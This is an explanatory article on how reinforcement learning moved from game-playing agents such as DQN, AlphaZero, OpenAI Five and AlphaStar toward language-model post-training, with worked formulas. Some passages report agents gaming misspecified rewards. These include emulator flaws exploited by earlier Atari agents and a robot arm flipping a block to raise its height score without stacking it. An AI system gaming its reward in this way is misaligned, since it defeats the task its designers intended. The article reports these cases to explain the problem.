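# Reinforcement learning's shift from game-playing agents to language model post-training, 2017 to 2025

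## What do reward, task and environment mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number for what it did, and adjusts to get higher numbers in future. It needs only a way to score the outcome, whereas in supervised learning people supply the correct answer to every training example. In 2017 the best-known reinforcement learning systems played games, including Atari games, Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. By 2025 the method's main use was to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, after they had learned to predict human text. Most of the vocabulary stayed the same, but several terms came to refer to rather different things.

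### One game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, which documents a version built for reinforcement learning, lists four actions: do nothing, fire (which serves the ball), move right, and move left. The points for breaking a brick depend on its colour, and the player has five lives.

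The agent chooses the actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on and gets observations from, which here means the emulator, a program that imitates the old console. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the environment as whatever the agent cannot change at will, so even a robot's own motors usually count as part of it.

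At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The emulator then advances the game and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the screen image as the observation and based the reward on the change in the game score. These observations were incomplete because the agent had no access to the emulator's internal state. A single frame also does not show which way a ball is moving, so the network received the last four frames together, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels.

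A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In modern systems it is usually a neural network whose last layer produces one number per action, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A Breakout policy with four equal logits would therefore choose each action a quarter of the time.

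One game of Breakout, from the first serve to the loss of the last life, is an episode, and the record of one complete attempt is a rollout. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the reward for a brick broken 60 steps from now counts about 0.55 times as much (0.99^60) as the reward for one broken immediately. In the version of Breakout where each action lasts four frames, 60 steps is about four seconds of play. OpenAI's teaching text *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* gives two reasons for discounting: rewards are better sooner than later, and an endless sum of rewards might not be finite without a discount.

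The value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. A screen where the ball is falling towards the paddle has a higher value than one where the ball has just slipped past, although the agent receives no reward at either moment.

With these terms the aim of reinforcement learning fits on one line. It is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

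$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ the discount, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the rollouts the policy might produce. We take an average because the policy samples its actions and the environment may also involve chance. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem is hard because the agent has to discover the rules of the environment by acting, whereas the classical theory of such problems assumes they are fully known.

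### How a score changes a policy

Mnih and colleagues trained their network to estimate how much return each action would bring, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate. The other main approach, and the one that matters most for language models, adjusts the action probabilities directly. Run the policy for a while. For every action it took, compare what followed with what was to be expected. If the result was better, change the network's weights so that the action becomes more probable in that situation; if it was worse, make the action less probable. As a formula, the policy gradient is

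$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of actions the policy took, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the direction in which to move them to make action $a_i$ more probable in situation $s_i$. The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ is the estimated amount by which the action beat a baseline, normally the value function. The rules of the game appear nowhere in the formula. OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization* shows why: the probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, the weights affect only the policy's, and so the environment's terms vanish from the gradient. The method needs samples from an environment and no equations for it, which is why one formula can serve for an arcade game and for written text.

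A softmax policy with two actions and both logits at 0 gives each action a probability of 0.5. If the policy picks action A and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5, the advantage is 0.5. The gradient of A's log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. Multiplying the gradient by the advantage and a learning rate of 1, then adding the result to the logits, moves them to +0.25 and −0.25. The probability of A rises to about 0.62, and that of B falls to about 0.38.

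The same example shows how a baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose B always earns 0. If the policy had picked B, the advantage would have been −0.5, and the logits would again have moved to +0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Without the baseline, picking A would raise A's logit by 0.5, and picking B would change nothing. The average change would still be 0.25, but individual updates would vary around it. In real problems, a good baseline never removes the noise this completely, but it still reduces it without changing the average update.

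A policy gradient can only strengthen actions that the policy tries. In Breakout, for example, an agent that keeps doing nothing leaves the game idle forever and gets no reward, according to the Farama Foundation page. A policy that never pressed fire would receive only zero rewards, and with a baseline of zero, its gradient would be zero too.

There is a second difficulty, which is that the formula holds only for rollouts from the current policy. After one update the policy has changed and the old rollouts are slightly out of date. But collecting new ones takes time, so it is tempting to squeeze several updates out of each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that doing this with the plain policy gradient often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy, PPO, tracks the ratio $\rho$ between an action's new probability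 and its probability when the batch was collected, and maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

with $\epsilon$ at, say, 0.2. Once a good action is more than 20 per cent likelier than it was, making it likelier still earns nothing. The same holds for a bad action that has become more than 20 per cent less likely. If a probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so later updates can correct it.

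In the two-action example, the first step raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.62, a ratio of about 1.24. This is already above 1.2, so with clipping, further passes over that sample change nothing. Without clipping, two more passes at the same learning rate would raise A's probability to about 0.80, based on one lucky try. Clipping did not stop the first step from overshooting 0.6, and it does not pull the policy back afterwards.

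Schulman and colleagues also tried penalising the KL divergence between the old and new policies. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first's probability to the second's. It is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.03 when the probabilities of two outcomes change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.62 and 0.38. They compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, the best KL version scored 0.74, and a version with neither clipping nor a penalty scored −0.39. The last score is negative because that version ended up far worse than a random policy on one task, a running robot called half cheetah.

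### A language model as a policy

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, a program samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result.

Pretraining produces these probabilities. The network processes a huge body of human writing, and at every position training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes this as imitation and illustrates its weakness with a racing game. Around 2009, the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a network to copy Ross's driving in SuperTuxKart. Ross rarely drifted towards the edge of the track, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from there, and after one small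 error the network tended to make a larger one. Early language models could go wrong in a similar way when writing long texts.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. For example, the model might be trained on questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued with more questions. Fine-tuning is one part of post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines as all training after the large-scale run on mainly web text. Reinforcement learning is another part, and by the time it begins the model has a strong prior, meaning the behaviour and knowledge already in the policy. Mnih and colleagues started each Atari network from random weights, but a pretrained language model can already write grammatical sentences and get many questions right, so it usually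 does something right that a reward can strengthen.

A language model counts as a policy without any change to its network, since it already gives a probability for each possible action. In *From r to Q* (2024), the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the environment responds by adding that token to the end. The model chooses from its whole vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more, compared with four actions in Breakout. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the episode ends when the model produces a special end token or reaches a length limit, and the reply gets a score only then.

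Because the score arrives once, at the end, and with no discount, the whole reply can also be treated as a single action. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) does this and classes the problem as a contextual bandit, in which the agent makes one choice and then receives a reward. Both descriptions give the same basic policy gradient. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and with a baseline that depends only on the prompt, the same advantage multiplies every term. If a 200-token solution takes a wrong turn in the middle and still reaches the right answer, the tokens of the wrong turn become more probable along with the rest. Training reinforces useful steps more than useless ones only over many attempts.

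Pretraining and reinforcement learning both adjust the log-probabilities of tokens. Pretraining uses tokens written by humans and weights them all equally. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the tokens, and the advantage determines whether to raise or lower each one's log-probability, and by how much.

### What "goal" can mean

People use the word "goal" loosely, and an agent's goal can mean the task someone wants done, the reward a program computes, or the environment in which the agent acts. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same.

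The reward used to train an agent can be a convenient substitute for its task. In Breakout, the player's task is to destroy the wall, and bricks of different colours are worth different points. During training, Mnih and colleagues changed every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that the same settings would work across games with very different scores. Every brick therefore earned the agent the same reward. The researchers acknowledged that this might hurt performance, since the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones. The task stayed the same in testing, but they measured performance by the game's real score.

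A reward that substitutes for the real goal can also fail outright. Sutton and Barto hold that any goal can be expressed as a reward, but they warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. In one of their exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for leaving a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. It shows no sign of improving, because escaping after ten steps earns the same return as escaping after ten thousand. The designer wanted a quick exit, but the reward didn't depend on speed. A reward of −1 for every step in the maze would have favored faster escapes.

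The environment can also change while the task and reward stay the same. Version v5 of Breakout replaces the agent's chosen action with its previous one with probability 0.25, which v4 never does. The bricks and points are identical, but a memorised sequence of moves that works in v4 may well fail in v5. This matters in practice. Mnih and colleagues note that earlier game-playing programs, trained repeatedly on an emulator that replayed identically, had learned to exploit design flaws in several Atari games.

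The gaps between task, reward and environment are wider for a language model. If someone asks for a proof, the task is to write a correct one, but the reward may come from a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from a program that compares the last line with a stored answer. The environment may be only the growing text, or it may be a computer with files and tools. Between 2017 and 2025, researchers changed all three at different times and for different reasons.

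## How were the game-playing agents trained, and what did they achieve?

A game's rules determine who wins or how many points a player scores, so researchers who trained agents on games had a reward to start from, although they often changed it. Four systems from 2013 to 2019 show the range of this work. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built deep Q-networks, AlphaZero and AlphaStar. OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, built OpenAI Five.

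### Deep Q-networks on Atari

Mnih and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, or DQN, on Breakout and six other Atari games. For each of the 4 to 18 actions a game allowed, the network estimated the return from taking that action and playing well afterwards. This estimate is called a Q-value. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random instead of taking the action with the highest Q-value, so that it kept trying actions it currently rated as poor. All of its choices were random at first, and a tenth were random after the first million frames.

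Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so the method builds its own training target out of the reward and the network's next estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Suppose the ball breaks a brick for a reward of 1, the network's estimate for the best action on the next screen is 3, and the discount is 0.99. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. If the network predicted 3.5, training raises its estimate towards 3.97.

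The network learns partly from its own estimates, and earlier researchers had found that this could make a neural network's estimates grow without bound. Mnih and colleagues avoided the problem with experience replay, storing the most recent million frames and training on random batches of 32 moments from them. Without this mixing, an agent that currently favoured moving left would train almost entirely on screens from the left-hand side. By 2015 the system had a second safeguard. It computed the training targets with a frozen copy of the network, refreshed only periodically, so that the targets did not shift with every update (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

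The agent learned entirely from its own play. Each of the 2013 networks trained on 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. The settings were the same for every game except Space Invaders. The agent normally chose an action on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible on those frames, so the researchers switched to every third.

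The 2013 agent averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 31 for an expert human player with about two hours of practice. It also beat the human at Pong and at the racing game Enduro. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored 1,705 to the human's 28,010, and it was also far behind on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues attributed these failures to the games requiring strategies that extend over long stretches of play.

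Two years later DeepMind published results on 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, reported that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and passed 75 per cent of a professional tester's level on more than half. On this scale, random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100. These summary figures can hide large differences between games. The same formula applied to the 2013 scores gives about 560 per cent for Breakout and about 6 per cent for Seaquest. On Breakout the 2015 agent learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. The agent received rewards only for knocking out bricks, and it found the tunnel because this knocked out more of them.

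DeepMind called the agent general-purpose, which was true of the method. But *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well. Each game needed a new network and training run.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In a two-player game, an agent can train by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, provides unlimited experience at roughly the right level of difficulty, because the opponent improves along with the agent.

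DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It was given only the rules and started from random play. Later that year, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with AlphaZero.

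AlphaZero's reward is the result of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Captured pieces earn nothing, so the program cannot collect reward by taking pieces while losing the game, a failure that Sutton and Barto describe. For chess, the observation is 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which encode where each type of piece stood over the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights. The network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible chess moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal moves to zero.

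For any position the network gives two outputs. The first, $\mathbf{p}$, is a probability for each move. The second, $v$, is a single number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. AlphaZero does not simply play the likeliest move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations:

1. Start at the current position and step forward through the moves explored so far. At each step choose the move with the highest sum of two quantities: the average value found beyond it, and a bonus proportional to $P/(1+N)$, where $P$ is the network's probability for the move and $N$ is the number of earlier visits.
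2. On reaching a position that is new to the search, run the network on it to get move probabilities and a value.
3. Use that value to update the averages of all the moves that led there.
4. Repeat, 800 times per move in training. The share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program picks its move from these.

The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search begins with moves the network likes and gradually concentrates on those that turn out well. The resulting probabilities are usually much better than the network's first impression. This is what makes the training work, because the network can learn from the search. Its loss function, the quantity that training reduces, is

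$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term, the squared difference between the actual result $z$ and the predicted result $v$, trains the network to judge positions. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term trains the network to choose moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. Suppose there are two legal moves and the network gives each a probability of 0.5, but the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on the first. Then $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is (0.75, 0.25) and the term is 0.69. If the network's probabilities changed to 0.75 and 0.25, the term would fall to 0.56, its minimum in this example.

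The third term is the sum of the squares of the network's weights $\theta$, multiplied by a small constant $c$. It keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent the network from fitting its training games too closely.

AlphaZero uses the results of games to train its network's value estimates. These estimates guide the search, and the network is trained to imitate the moves the search favors. Better estimates make the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate. AlphaZero does not use a policy gradient, so the result of a game never directly raises or lowers the probability of a move.

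Search also accounts for much of the playing strength. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing the move it gave the highest probability each time, was rated 3,055. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games. But this kind of search needs the exact rules of the game to work out what each move leads to, and the programmers supplied them.

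In an earlier, three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of its own training.

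AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, playing 44 million games, or roughly 1,350 a second. Training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs. The 2017 preprint reported no losses in 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, but each side had a fixed minute per move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a fuller test, in which each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero. Again, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

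### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Most of the map is hidden at any moment. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) compares this with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

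At each step the agent received about 16,000 values from the game engine, such as the health and position of each visible unit. OpenAI avoided screen images because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation required. The agent had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero. Five copies of one network, with about 159 million weights, controlled the five heroes. OpenAI also simplified parts of the game by restricting matches to 17 of the 117 heroes and using hand-written scripts to decide which items to buy.

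OpenAI Five learned with PPO, without tree search, by playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. PPO allows several updates from each batch of experience, but using each piece of data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning. The team therefore aimed to use each piece about once, which required generating new games very quickly.

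The task was to win, but the reward covered a good deal more. Members of the team who knew Dota wrote a list of events at the start of the project and hardly changed it afterwards. Some of the entries were:

| Event | Reward | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gained it |
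| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gained it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who made the kill |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The number for a kill is negative because a kill also brings gold and experience, and the team judged the total too high without a deduction. On the same list, 1,000 gold was worth 6, more than winning the game.

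Three adjustments followed. The program subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It shrank every reward except the one for winning by a factor of 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise have swamped early ones. And it shared rewards within the team according to a setting called team spirit, $\tau$:

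$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

where $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned and $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average. If one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, a team spirit of 0 leaves the 10 where it is, and a team spirit of 1 gives everyone 2. At 0.5 the first hero gets 6 and the others get 1 each. OpenAI wanted full sharing in the end, but found that less sharing early on gave each hero a clearer signal about its own play.

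Berner and colleagues say they used intermediate rewards, rather than rewarding only the win, because it is hard to work out which of many actions led to a result, a problem called credit assignment. The agent's discount factor was usually 0.9993 per step, so a win 20,000 steps away counted for less than a millionth of its value, and a reward for winning would have been negligible for most of the game. The intermediate rewards arrived within seconds or minutes of the actions that earned them.

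The agent could learn from wins alone, but not efficiently. In a small experiment, OpenAI removed all the other rewards and raised the discount factor to 0.99996, at which a win 20,000 steps away keeps about 45 per cent of its value. The agent reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which random play is 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 per cent of games. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners scored about 100, and the version that beat the world champions scored 254. Because wins are a sparse reward, the win-only agent needed far more experience than one with the full reward to reach the same level. Nobody has shown how far it would have gone with the full training budget.

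OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent, from June 2018 to April 2019, using about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second). In August 2018 the agent lost two exhibition games to strong human teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

OpenAI then let the public play against the agent for four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. That figure includes 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun, all of which OpenAI counted as wins. The agent still won about 99 per cent of the other 4,117 games. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

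### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is usually a contest between two players, who gather resources, build an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, released a version for reinforcement learning that could reward an agent for either the final result or changes in a running score for resources, units and buildings. The score changes give much more frequent feedback but are only loosely related to winning. Standard algorithms made no significant progress on the full game.

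*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar. Every agent first learned to imitate human players. In reinforcement learning, agents received a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. The main agents could also earn extra rewards for following strategies sampled from human games. Agents observed lists of visible units and their attributes, with full detail only inside a movable camera view like a human player's. Each action specified what to do, with which units, where, and when to observe the game again, which gave about 10^26 possibilities at each step. To keep the contest fair, DeepMind limited the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds.

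In plain self-play, an agent trains only against its current self and can cycle through strategies without improving, a problem that matters a great deal in StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that mostly plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, beating its latest self each time. In DeepMind's tests, an agent trained this way had an average win rate of 46 per cent against whichever of its past versions was hardest for it to beat. Three methods that included past opponents kept the figure at about 70 per cent.

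AlphaStar used a league of agents with different roles. Main agents trained to beat every other agent. Main exploiters played against the main agents to find their weaknesses, even with strategies that would have failed against any other agent. League exploiters searched for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The program periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as a permanent opponent, and by the end of training it had saved almost 900 copies.

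About half of a main agent's games were against frozen opponents, and it met the difficult ones most often. Its chance of meeting a given opponent was proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is its probability of beating that opponent and $p$ sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With $p = 2$, an opponent it beat half the time would have a weight of 0.25, one it beat 90 per cent of the time 0.01, and one it always beat 0. In a smaller test, adding main exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

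Twelve agents trained together for 44 days. Each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The final main agents then played on the public server under anonymous accounts. They ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players and reached Grandmaster level, the top league, with all three races. Because the accounts were anonymous, opponents could not study AlphaStar and return with a plan, so the ranking does not measure how well it would have held up against people trying to exploit it. OpenAI's four days of public matches tested this better, though in a different game.

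### The end of the Atari programme

Tree search needs the rules of the game, which makes it a poor fit for Atari games played from the screen. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a DeepMind program that removed this requirement. MuZero converts the current observation into a list of internal numbers, then predicts the reward and the new internal numbers that would follow a possible action. From these numbers it estimates which moves are promising and how the game will go, so it can search ahead using its own predictions. It set a new record on Atari and remained superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, though it still had to play the real games to collect training data.

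A few Atari games had remained too hard for every agent, mostly because their rewards are rare or arrive very late. *Agent57* (2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual test set. The agent trained a family of policies, from ones that mainly explored to ones that only pursued the score, and a controller learned which to use at each stage of training.

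Agent57 needed an extremely large amount of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 90 billion frames per game, about 47 years of continuous play. On the game Alien, it scored about 3,100 after one billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. MEME, the newer agent in the same comparison, reached 84,000 after one billion. Agents had by then beaten every game, so researchers had turned to achieving the same result with less play.

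### What the systems shared

All of this depended on simulators that were cheap to run. Each of AlphaStar's twelve agents trained on 16,000 simultaneous StarCraft matches. An Atari emulator or a chess program needs far less computing power than StarCraft. Losing a simulated game also does no damage, and the computer can start another. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues had listed ease of simulation among the reasons to use games, along with clear measures of success.

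Automatic scoring mattered just as much. People chose the rewards for OpenAI Five, but a program could then apply them to every step of every game. Likewise, no one had to watch AlphaZero's 44 million chess games to decide who had won. Because scoring an attempt took almost no effort, the amount of training depended almost entirely on the supply of computers.

The networks' skills, however, did not transfer to other games. AlphaZero's chess network was of no use for shogi, and AlphaStar needed a different network for each race within StarCraft. Even updates to Dota 2 were a problem for OpenAI Five. The team modified its network more than twenty times during training, a process they called surgery, to carry its skill over to new versions of the game and of their own code. Afterwards they trained another agent from random weights on the final version alone. This took two months and about a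 fifth of the computing used for the original, and the new agent won more than 98 per cent of its games against the one that had defeated the world champions.

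## Why did success in games not carry over to other tasks?

Researchers knew that the game-playing networks were narrow. When OpenAI launched its Universe platform in December 2016, it noted that AlphaGo could easily beat you at Go but could not learn another board game from your explanation. OpenAI's remedy was to train agents on many more games, and eventually on everything else people do with a computer.

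### Universe and World of Bits

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) turned ordinary programs into reinforcement learning environments. The agent saw the screen as pixels and acted through a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could train on any task a person can do at a computer. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games made with Flash. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly.

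Jack Clark (2016) announced the launch on OpenAI's behalf in the newsletter *Import AI* and suggested that the strategic competition in AI was now over environments and computation rather than static datasets. But much of the progress of the next few years came from a static dataset, the text of the web.

The part of Universe that dealt with web pages was called World of Bits. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) argued in *World of Bits* that simulated games lacked the realism of tasks built on things people made for their own use. The starter set had 80 small web pages, with tasks ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received flight details and had to search for the flight on a recorded copy of a booking site.

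Rewards were hard to obtain outside Atari. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games in OpenAI's Universe release had a reward function. An Atari emulator keeps the score at a known place in memory, but every Flash game stores it differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen. Exploration was also harder. An agent learned Pong in an hour, but on some browser tasks reinforcement learning had trouble finding any successful sequence of actions. Copying human demonstrations solved those tasks.

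OpenAI gave up on Universe within sixteen months. In *Retro Contest* (2018), the company said it had not got good results because the environments kept running while the agent was deciding, could run only in real time, and often detected the game's state incorrectly from the screen. The real-time limit removed one of the main advantages of simulated games, which is that they can run faster than real time. A notice on the code for *Universe* directs users to its replacement, *Gym Retro*, which went back to old console games running in emulators. OpenAI archived *Gym Retro* as well in May 2026.

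The contest that launched Gym Retro tested a modest kind of transfer, from some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games to others. Researchers usually tested an agent in the environment where it had trained, which favours memorisation, so OpenAI tested agents on new levels. Each algorithm had about 18 hours of play on each new level. Human players had one hour, after two hours of practice on other levels, and scored far higher. Earlier experience did help the algorithms, since training a PPO network on other Sonic levels first nearly doubled its score, but Sonic levels resemble each other much more than a game resembles a booking site.

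### The criticisms of 2017 and 2018

While OpenAI was trying to widen the set of environments, other researchers questioned how well the methods worked on the existing ones. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained the half-cheetah robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed enough to look like the results of two separate algorithms. Papers at the time often compared methods on five runs or fewer, so some of the improvements they reported may have been luck. Henderson and colleagues also found that different published programs for the same algorithm gave very different results.

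Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, collected further complaints in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, before its median score across the Atari games passed the human level. Most people pick up these games in minutes. Irpan also gave examples of rewards that didn't match the intended task. In one, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and part of the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking anything.

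Success in games may have failed to carry over mainly because reinforcement learning needed so many samples. Sensitivity to the random seed made it hard to know which methods worked, but it cannot be the main reason, since PPO was later used to train language models. A computer can generate 83 hours of Atari play quickly by running many emulators at once, but needing that much experience would be a serious obstacle if a person had to judge every attempt. Irpan thought good priors might reduce the number of samples needed, and two later game projects tested that idea.

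### Human games in AlphaStar

AlphaStar's imitation stage used 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 per cent of StarCraft II players, and the policy that resulted from imitation alone ranked above 84 per cent of human players. Vinyals and colleagues then measured what this human data contributed to reinforcement learning, by training agents that used more or less of it:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
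|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies sampled from human games as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated 0, and the game's weakest built-in opponent, Very Easy, is rated 418. The agent without human data was therefore much worse than an opponent meant for complete beginners.

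The third row is perhaps the most surprising. Starting from a good imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. It added a further 380 when training included the penalty, which grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and the imitation policy. Vinyals and colleagues use flying units to explain the difficulty. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it does not yet know how to use them. Reinforcement learning therefore discourages aircraft, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of well-chosen steps needed to make them useful. With the penalty, the agent keeps trying the options that human players use long enough to learn their value.

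These tests used one map, one race and at most 10 billion training steps, so an agent without human data might have improved further with more training. Some games also don't require human data. AlphaGo Zero used none, though it had the exact rules and a tree search. OpenAI Five didn't imitate human games either, but its hand-written rewards contained quite a lot of information about how people play. AlphaStar's main reward was the result of the match, so most of its human knowledge had to come from the recordings.

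### Video PreTraining in Minecraft

AlphaStar could imitate people because the game's publisher had released recordings that included every command. Most activities on a computer are recorded only as videos, which show the effects of key presses and mouse movements but not the actions themselves. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) worked around the missing action data in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools.

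Researchers paid people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their keyboard and mouse input. They trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to identify the player's action at each moment of a video. This is easier than predicting a player's next action because the network can use later frames as well as earlier ones. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate the labelled play, much as a language model learns to predict text.

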